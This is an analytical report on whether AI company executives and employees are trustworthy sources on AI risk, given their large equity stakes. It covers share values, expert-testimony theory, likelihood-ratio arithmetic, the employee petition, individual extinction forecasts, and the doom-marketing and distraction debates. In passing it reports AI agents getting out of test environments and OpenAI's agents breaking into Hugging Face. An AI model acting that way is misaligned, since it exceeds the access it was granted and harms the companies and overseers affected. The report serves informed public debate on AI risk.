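# AI company leaders and staff as authorities on AI risk despite their conflicts of interest

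## The speakers, what they see and what they stand to gain

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some leaders of frontier companies have warned for years that their technology could do enormous harm, either because someone uses it as a weapon or because humans lose control of it. A few have estimated the probability. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%.

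In 2026 the warnings spread from company leaders to staff. In late July, more than 1,000 employees across the major companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, another researcher there said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade.

Some observers regard company insiders as the best available witnesses on AI risk, since they work with systems the public has never seen. Others see their warnings as advertising, or as an attempt to get rules that favor big firms. Still others think the companies understate the danger, and some doubt that working on a model teaches anyone much about catastrophes.

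### Who speaks

Insiders, meaning current executives and employees, hold many different roles. A chief executive sees budgets and summaries of test results on unreleased models, and talks with investors and governments, but he seldom runs a test himself. He may also own a large stake in the company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Amodei held about 240.6 million Anthropic shares before the firm listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and he sold about 3.4 million of them in the offering. At the offer price of $83, his remaining shares were worth roughly $19.7 billion, or a little less after subtracting the cost of exercising his options.

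Research leaders follow training runs as they happen and often learn what a new model can do before the chief executive does. At Anthropic, they have about as much money at stake. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model), each held about 242 million shares, slightly more than Amodei, the chief executive, according to a table in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anyone who discounts Amodei's views because of his stake has the same reason to discount Kaplan's and Olah's.

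A rank-and-file researcher knows one project closely and the rest of the company through colleagues and internal messages. Researchers' shares are also worth far more than their salaries. Anthropic had about 5,300 workers at the end of September, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* values their combined stake at about $232 billion at the offer price, or $44 million each on average. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that 96% of staff hold more than $1 million and about 600 people more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity, the part that already belongs to them. Both firms rely on models because the filing does not list what individual employees own. Staff could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the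 first day and up to another 35% after the results for 2026, so most of an employee's fortune still depends on the share price.

Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and they are often the first to learn of an incident. They receive the same kind of shares as other employees. As critics of the alarm often point out, they also benefit when their company takes the danger seriously, because a company that thought it small would need fewer of them.

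Former employees who speak publicly about the firm no longer answer to its managers, but their knowledge of it stops on their last day and, in this field, is out of date within months. They may still own vested shares or want a new job, an audience or funding for a cause.

Some of these people plan to give much of the money away. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares and receive a three-to-one match from the company, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. The pledges reduce what speakers can spend on themselves, but speakers still have an interest in the share price because it affects how much their charities receive.

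### The money at stake

A frontier company's valuation depends on what is counted. Anthropic's offer price of $83 valued it at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and $1.5 trillion with employees' options and restricted stock included, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Accounts of the first day's trading differ in the same way. The shares closed at $97.17, which valued the company at $1.27 trillion according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, and at $1.75 trillion according to International Business Times. Between the offering and the close, the value had passed $2 trillion for a few hours. By early December it was near $1.4 trillion, according to Under30CEO's *OpenAI Valuation Pressure Grows as Its Mega Round Stalls*.

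According to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $4.59 billion in 2025. It was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Khaleej Times also gives an annualised run rate of $81 billion at the end of October. A run rate extrapolates revenue from a recent period to a full year, so it is a projection rather than actual income.

OpenAI is still private, so its value depends on what investors agree to pay. In early November it reportedly raised a first instalment of $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. By about the start of December it was struggling to complete a round of up to $20 billion at that valuation, having sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September, according to Sky News Arabia (2026), in *OpenAI struggles to close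 a $20 billion funding round*, which relayed the Financial Times. The same report says OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the latest quarter and expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, with a stock-market listing in the first half of 2027. OpenAI's people are therefore speaking while the company is selling shares, and what investors come to believe about its models over the next few months will affect the price.

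Insiders at Google DeepMind and Meta work for publicly traded companies that earn most of their money from advertising, and the value of their shares depends less on what the public thinks of any one AI model.

### Which way an interest pushes

In this report, a speaker has a conflict of interest when they gain or lose by what listeners come to believe, whether or not this changes what they say. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, use a related definition from research ethics, in which personal interests interfere with the duties of a role, and they stress that much of the effect is unconscious. Their evidence comes mainly from medicine, where researchers have found that gifts and payments sway doctors who say they are unaffected. Sincerity is therefore a weak defence, because an AI researcher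 can sincerely believe a warning or a reassurance partly because it is comfortable to believe.

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps less than one might hope. Hagendorff and Meding cite experiments in which listeners did not discount a biased adviser's advice enough after he declared his interest, and some trusted him more. Having declared it, the adviser could also feel less guilty about exaggerating. Disclosure was also rare in machine learning research. Hagendorff and Meding searched more than 10,000 papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three papers.

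The direction of AI companies' bias is hard to determine, though people usually assume they know it. Talk of danger can make a product seem powerful, and it can help bring about regulatory capture, where rules serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Ghaffary notes that critics have long dismissed the executives' predictions for these reasons. But a firm that wants customers and shareholders also has reason to sound calm. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raises the question of how lawyers would include a possible end of civilisation in the risk factors that a company gives investors before going public.

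Anthropic's prospectus, which came out in October, warned among other things that advanced systems could produce outputs that people might read as "coercive, deceptive, or manipulative" (Cyprus Mail, *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO*, 2026). Mowshowitz read it closely and thought it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", with only brief mention of extinction (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He is only one reader, and he was likely to find the passage thin because he takes extinction risk very seriously. Still, his reading fits the expectation that a company's incentive to reassure is strongest in a prospectus.

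Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of money through its corporate structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to weigh the public benefit alongside shareholders' returns, and a trust whose financially disinterested members can elect most of the board. The founders, however, jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The trust may restrain what the company does, but it has no obvious effect on what an employee with $44 million in shares is inclined to believe.

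### The listener's problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examines the general problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice who can't judge a subject himself has to decide whom to believe when two people who claim expertise in it contradict each other. Goldman distinguishes being an expert, which means having many true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions in it, from merely having a reputation as one. The novice sees reputations, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help him tell who is an expert.

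A novice can start with the arguments the experts give. Many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. With AI companies, some premises are secret as well as technical. The novice can still notice whether one side answers the other's objections and gets no reply, which Goldman accepts as a fallible sign of superior knowledge. Goldman warns that quickness and polish are poor signs, since a good debater or a well-coached witness has them too.

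Goldman's main point about agreement among experts is that numbers add little weight unless the people who agree have judged at least partly independently. If a guru has a thousand disciples who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. A second opinion adds weight only if its holder would have been more likely to disagree had the first person been wrong, for instance because he ran his own experiment, or because he looked for flaws in the first person's reasoning and found none. This applies to the petition with its thousand signatures. Colleagues at one firm have the same managers, read the same internal documents and eat lunch together, and many of them applied there because they already held certain views. Agreement between two researchers at rival companies who ran different tests may be stronger evidence than agreement among a hundred such colleagues.

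A novice can also ask how other experts rate the speaker, including through degrees and other credentials. For AI insiders, this is strong evidence that they can build models, but it is much less clear whether it shows that they can make good predictions about civilisation.

To illustrate how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. (Some of that gap could come from companies sponsoring trials of drugs they already expected to work.) He worries more about a bias shared by a whole research community, because then the experts who corroborate a claim have it too. One of his examples is a field that habitually overstates its evidence to protect its funding, and some critics accuse AI safety researchers of doing this.

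The last kind of evidence is the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. His example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130. Hardly anyone can verify the prediction now, but anyone there will be able to on the day. If someone keeps getting such claims right, a novice has good reason to believe their next one.

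*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) disputes that laypeople can reliably move from doubt to a better justified judgement by assessing testifiers through indirect signs. This is a fair worry about close calls, but it has less force when a listener uses Goldman's list only to decide how much a given statement should change his view.

### How far a warning should move a listener

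Goldman measures this with a ratio: how likely the speaker is to say the thing if it is true, divided by how likely he is to say it if it is false. Statisticians call it the likelihood ratio. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some AI danger is real. An insider warns of it. This insider would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real, but he profits from alarm and would warn with probability 0.6 even if it were not. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The listener's new belief is

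(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14%.

For a speaker who would warn with a probability of only 0.1 if there were no danger, the ratio is 9, and the same calculation gives 0.09 / 0.18, or 50%. Both speakers may use identical words, and the results differ only because the second speaker is less likely to warn when there is no danger.

The arithmetic also applies when insiders stay silent, and when speakers stand to gain from reassuring people. The probabilities below are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real insider.

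| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| No interest either way | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 1.2% |
| Profits from reassurance | 0.3 | 0.02 | 62.5% | 7.4% |

A warning from a person who profits from calm is the most telling of the three, while reassurance from the same person is very weak evidence, moving the listener only from 10% to 7.4%. The direction of an interest therefore deserves more attention than its size. A listener who knows that an executive owns $20 billion in shares, but not whether fear raises or lowers the share price, cannot yet tell which row the executive belongs in.

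When a second speaker also warns, the listener multiplies the first speaker's ratio by a second one. This is the probability that the second speaker would warn, given that the first has, if the danger is real, divided by the same probability if it is not. If the second speaker only echoes the first, this ratio is 1 and the listener's belief stays at 14.3%. If he judged independently and is equally prone to alarm, the two warnings together raise it to 20%. A listener who treated a thousand signatures on a petition as a thousand independent warnings would become practically certain of the danger, which the petition clearly doesn't justify.

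### Reports and forecasts

Insiders make two kinds of statements, which need different checks. A report is a claim about something the speaker has observed, such as "our agents got out of their test environment." A forecast is a claim about what will or may happen, such as "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone." The same person may make both kinds of claim together.

Goldman compares judging experts to judging eyewitnesses, and the comparison fits reports from inside AI companies well. A juror who did not see the crime can find out whether the witness was there and whether her eyesight is good. Someone who hears a report from inside an AI company can ask whether the speaker worked on that system, whether there are logs, and whether an outside party saw the same thing. A speaker's interests are less able to distort a claim that others can check. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke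 into another company's website in the summer of 2026, that company had its own evidence of the break-in.

A conflict of interest has more room to distort forecasts than eyewitness reports, because being present settles very little about the future. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, spoke that month of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He may have excellent reasons, but they cannot be checked the way a log file can, so readers have to judge the forecast mostly by his track record. Extinction forecasts cannot supply that record. If one comes true, nobody will be left to score it, and if the forecast is a 10% chance within ten years, ten safe years are the likely outcome even if it is right. It is more useful to score the same people's nearer-term claims, such as the date by which a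 model will manage a given task.

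## The view that people inside the companies are the best witnesses

People who trust insiders most point to what insiders have seen. Staff work with a new model while it is still in training, and they learn how it misbehaves before the public can use it. Late in September 2026, for instance, OpenAI said it had held back a model more powerful than the one it had just launched, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Outsiders could learn little about that model except from people who had used it. Outside testers don't always get to examine a model before its release, either. Earlier that month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, before releasing it (Gaydio, a British radio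 station, relayed the report).

NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* (2026) puts the view this way: "When the companies themselves raise the alarm, we should listen". A writer for Deseret News (2026) hoped that governments, having ignored earlier calls for a brake on AI, would at least listen to "the individuals in the trenches".

NDTV also reports that AI companies justify their work by arguing that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, just as engineers can study a spacecraft's safety on the ground but can't really test it without going to space. If so, an academic who has never trained a frontier model can study AI safety but can't really test it. The argument is convenient for firms that want to keep building, but it may still be true.

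Some claims do seem to require inside knowledge. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks models are improving faster than people's ability to control them, according to NDTV. Outsiders can roughly track how fast models are improving through released products, but people's ability to control them depends partly on safety work inside the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has the same access, but his remark in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" is much less informative.

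### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

Insiders' access would count for little if they were lying. In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to rule that out in an essay called *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He calls three charges "clearly false": that the warnings are advertising, that they are a bid for regulatory capture, and that they distract the public from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use.

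Alexander begins with experts outside the companies, who he says worry just as much. He cites a survey of AI researchers and two of the three scientists who won the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism in 2023 and said he regretted his life's work. Geoffrey Hinton quit Google the same year to warn the public, and has put the chance that his invention destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. Alexander then writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, but he has just said that Hinton left Google, so Hinton should be counted among the former employees.

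The third laureate, Yann LeCun, is not worried, and Alexander fairly points out that he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. But if a stake in a company makes LeCun's calm suspect, Amodei's alarm deserves scrutiny for the same reason. Of the three laureates, only Bengio is both worried and clearly unaffiliated.

Alexander's list of people who left the companies and still warn about AI has a similar problem. One of them is Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research non-profit and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. By the time the essay appeared, he was back at OpenAI, on the board of its non-profit. Alexander also quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei said that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano, with whom he had written a well-known paper on AI safety. Their agreement about the danger today is worth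 something, but because they are former teammates, it isn't fully independent.

If outsiders really are as worried as insiders, that is good evidence that money doesn't explain the insiders' alarm. It would also weaken the argument from access, because people who have never seen an unreleased model would have reached the same conclusion as people who work with one every day. Whatever persuaded both groups was probably available to both. A defender of access could reply that outsiders worry partly because of what insiders have told them, but then the outsiders are not independent confirmation. Alexander's comparison helps to show that insiders are honest, but it gives no reason to think that they know better.

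His argument from dates is stronger. Several leaders who warn now were warning before they had an AI company to promote:

- Amodei took part in a debate about AI safety strategy in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. The record runs to 62 pages, and the other participants included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI wiping out humanity.
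- Elon Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon with artificial intelligence", called it the biggest existential threat and wanted regulatory oversight. After a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, he agreed to give $10 million to the cause.
- Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

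These statements, as Alexander quotes them, are hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone invented the danger to sell chatbots. They are weaker evidence of the leaders' present judgement, which may have shifted towards their own interests since they acquired their stakes. Their beliefs could also be wrong, however long they have held them. The 2013 debate shows that Amodei took the question seriously, but not how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

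Cynics who suspect regulatory capture can also cite Altman's 2015 text. He wanted governments to regulate the technology, and hoped that regulation "would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He wrote this, however, before he had an AI company that such regulation might favor.

The early statements and the companies may also share a cause, since someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful has a reason both to fear it and to build it first. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic believed that models would keep improving greatly with more computing power, almost without limit, and that they needed strong guardrails. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Alexander speculated that DeepMind had hoped to gather the AI talent in one place under safety-conscious people, so that they could check their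 work at leisure instead of racing. If the firms grew partly out of a circle of worried people, we would expect their leaders to be worried whether or not the worry is well founded.

One episode in Amodei's history counts for more than his early opinions. In 2017 he hired a policy adviser at OpenAI, Page Hedley, who proposed to executives that a coalition of AI labs might avert a "catastrophic" arms race and eventually work with an international body akin to NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept going back to how the company could raise more money and win. By that account, Amodei's side was pushing for cooperation when the company's president saw no advantage in it. When Amodei calls for coordination between companies now, he is repeating a proposal from a time when it brought him little benefit.

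But someone who was already warning in 2013, before anybody had built anything like today's models, would probably warn in 2026 whatever the latest tests showed. The likelihood ratio of his warning is then near 1, so a listener learns hardly anything about those models from it.

A change of position tells more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Altman as a leading proponent of accelerating AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the newest models are dangerous, and that an accelerationist executive would say such things with probability 0.3 if they were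 and 0.05 if they weren't. These numbers are invented, but they would take the listener to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.075, or 40%.

The true shift should be smaller because the break-in was public, and most listeners had already changed their minds in response. Only what Altman knew beyond the news reports should move them further.

Alexander's last argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. This is plausible for the advertising theory, since few firms promote a product by saying it may kill their customers. But the argument only counts against deliberate plots, and bias doesn't have to be deliberate. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) quotes Max von Thun, the director of Open Markets Institute Europe, who thinks many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". He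 doesn't allege a plot, but he still sees a conflict of interest, because OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums while cheaper models catch up with theirs.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees have less control over a company's message than its executives do, and in 2026 many employees spoke up while still employed. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of rival firms published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

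This request is narrower than many accounts of it suggest. NDTV, for example, describes the letter as a call for a slowdown, but the signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", according to the full text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They argue that automated AI research might push models' abilities past what people can understand or control, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to hold back alone. A person could sign the letter without believing that anyone should slow down today or that extinction is likely.

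A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the signatory list on launch day. It holds 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic staff, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Meta AI and of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, but also a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive who sells to the public sector. People in these last three jobs may have thought hard about the question, but they probably have little contact with unreleased models at work, so the signature count overstates the number of witnesses.

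Seventy signatories added a public comment. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment preparedness at OpenAI, fears a race to the bottom between countries that none of them will win, according to Deseret News. Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, says that fewer than 10,000 people work full-time on reducing the risks. Both may be right, but someone outside an AI company could have made either point.

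Nearly half of the signatures come from Anthropic, which chooses its staff partly by their attitude to safety. In a "culture interview", it asks applicants about safety measures that might cost the company revenue. Some candidates remember a version in which the stock crashes to zero, according to The State of AI, a newsletter relaying Axios's reporting. Two former employees told Axios that the question about revenue is new, though co-founder Daniela Amodei has said that some form of the interview has existed from the start. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that employees of frontier companies in general are "a highly idiosyncratic crowd", deeply convinced of AI's singular importance.

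The 533 signatures equal about a tenth of the staff Anthropic had two months later. Goldman's point about disciples applies to these signatories, because Anthropic had selected them for similar views and they had seen their chief executive sign too. Signing probably did them little harm, since Anthropic and OpenAI both soon endorsed the letter. The agreement across rival firms is also less independent than it looks, because everyone who signed had been reading about the same break-in for a week.

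### Hubinger's statement

Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly backed Jacob Coxon with a forecast of more than 10%. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote in September. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing.

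The claims in the post deserve different degrees of trust. Hubinger said that the risk from present models "is low", Gaydio reports. He was in a position to know, and Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in a Risk Report published three weeks earlier. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* describes the report, in which Anthropic judged that the models covered were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions, partly because they probably lacked the ability. Anthropic was assessing its own products, so its agreement with Hubinger adds little evidence.

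He also said that AI's use of its abilities to build a smarter successor "is happening faster than we thought". Only an insider can say what people at Anthropic had expected, and a report of a change is more informative than a long-held fear. His third claim was that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control. Hubinger would know if there were one, and the admission is unflattering to his employer, though Anthropic had acknowledged in March 2023 that making powerful systems reliably safe was an unsolved problem.

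The figure of more than 10% is a forecast, and Hubinger's access supports it only indirectly, through what he has seen of the pace of research and the lack of a plan. Someone who accepts both observations could still arrive at 1% or 50%.

### The Palisade interviews

In September, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems might escape control, published video interviews with twelve current and former AI company staff on frominside.ai. Several gave odds. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

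The interviewees' accounts of working inside the firms may be better evidence than the odds they give. Employees said that the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. One would expect the opposite if the firms were encouraging alarm for profit. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, found that the organisation was becoming more siloed and the technology's direction harder to influence. Irving, who now works at a non-profit, told Reuters that the companies were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem" and should just slow down. He would be unlikely to say that if he were merely echoing Amodei or Altman.

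The sample has serious limits, some of which Palisade acknowledges in the project's FAQ. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those who agreed to talk tended to have something to say, and safety teams are over-represented. It had filmed 22 interviews and released 12. Palisade also has its own position, as Palisade Research's *About Palisade* lists slowing potentially dangerous research among its aims. Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee who had worked at Anthropic, once helped to build its information security team and was Palisade's director in 2024 (Filan, 2024, *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*).

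The testimonies also overlap. Hubinger, Coxon, Nanda and Mary Phuong, another interviewee from Google DeepMind, all signed "Pacing the Frontier", so anyone who treats the letter, Hubinger's post and the videos as separate evidence counts some people twice.

Who stays at a company also affects which views interviewers hear. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduces the risks. This may well be true of him, but it means that the worried people who stay are those who have found a reason to think that staying helps, and their salaries give them an incentive to think so. When the interview turned to the marketing theory, Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. This is honest, but as Hagendorff and Meding noted of such disclosures, it may make some viewers trust her more.

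## The view that the warnings serve the companies

Many people already had the suspicions that Mary Phuong invited. They accuse the companies of using their warnings to advertise their products, to draw attention away from the harm AI does now, and to seek rules that only the largest firms can meet. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the last two accusations together in October 2023. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "fear-mongering" and attempted regulatory capture, and said that talk of superintelligence diverted attention from problems such as the exploitation of workers.

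The charges depend on different facts, so a listener can reject one of them and keep the others.

### Promotion

Warnings that AI is dangerous may help sell it, because they suggest to buyers and investors that it is powerful. Critics call this "doom marketing". Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) quotes LeCun telling people in May 2026 not to listen to chief executives, because they "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He was answering Amodei's forecasts of lost white-collar jobs. The charge fits those forecasts well, since telling employers that AI will soon do office work also advertises a product they could buy.

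Altman has made the same accusation against Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos to a few selected organisations and warned about its hacking abilities. Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and offering the people under it a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He also had a commercial interest, since he was arguing for OpenAI's policy of broader releases.

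Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to the cynics, partly because Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous for the public and then, two months later, released Fable, a version with guardrails. But a careful company would also hold a model back until its safeguards were ready. Telling caution from self-interest would require knowing whether the safeguards work and whether outsiders found the model as capable as Anthropic claimed.

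Warnings promote a product only if listeners take the danger as a sign that the product is powerful and believe that the company can keep the product under control. Warnings about hacking meet both conditions. If a bank hears that a model can find holes in its software, the bank will want to use that model before a criminal does. Warnings about extinction don't meet the second condition, and few people would pay for something that they expect to turn on them.

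LeCun seems to agree. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the message that AI can kill us all "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". This is hard to reconcile with his remark in May unless one separates claims that a product is powerful from claims that it may end the world. He also called Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings and isn't using them as a clever campaign.

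Investors may react differently from customers. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, thinks that Altman, by predicting mass job losses, was telling investors that they must not miss the boom. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, thinks the calls for caution are meant to please investors before the companies list their shares, according to an Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. In his view, the companies are presenting themselves as the safest bet by emphasizing prudence rather than power.

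Neither man gives figures that link a warning to money raised. Investment and alarm have grown together, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry.

### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a fellow at the Risk & Security Lab at the University of California, Berkeley. She told the Associated Press that the public was once again discussing existential risk "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". Her example was military technology, in which AI systems already help kill people. The Los Angeles Times story also lists mass surveillance, data centres' effects on the environment, and hacking incidents as subjects the companies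 would rather avoid.

If she is right, any company with military customers or data centres to build benefits, because journalists and legislators have limited time and spend less of it on those subjects. Hacking is a weak example on the list, because people who warn about loss of control often discuss the break-in at Hugging Face rather than drawing attention away from it.

The technology writer Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, mainly blames the press. He calls its obsession with doomsday a misdirection from the deadlier fact that America's public-interest regulators no longer work. He is concerned about companies that use automation to deny people health care or undermine unions. This version of the view doesn't require any company to plan a distraction, since media funded by advertising have their own reasons to publish frightening stories.

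Bode concedes that the speed and scale of automated hacking are frightening, and thinks researchers' alarm about that is mostly authentic. He is much harsher about warnings of extinction, which he treats as claims that software will gain human-level awareness. The warnings don't depend on that premise. OpenAI's agents were able to break into a company's systems whether or not they had such awareness.

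The charge predates the events of 2026. In March 2023 an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and researchers who study bias and discrimination objected that it ignored harms the industry was already causing. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, these researchers feared that a focus on existential risk would divert funding and regulators' attention from present harms, and even help companies recruit. Bristow and colleagues also warn against sorting everyone into two camps, because people in both support many of the same policies and doubt that technology companies take ethics seriously.

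Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines, with short texts, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

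Everyone then rated the risks. The table gives the change in average rating among people who read the catastrophe headlines. A dash means the article gives no figure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
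| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurs (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. Their concern about immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose, though only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In Study 2 concern fell by 0.42, as it would if the headlines distracted readers from immediate harm, but the fall narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. In Study 3 people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

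This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people less concerned about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence against Shoker, because a person can take both dangers seriously, but a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't use that time for other harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. The article's examples of immediate harm include misinformation and deepfake pornography, but not weapons or data centres. The experiments also varied the headlines' topics but not the speaker, so they can't show how people react when the warning comes from a company that profits from AI.

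The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from these experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

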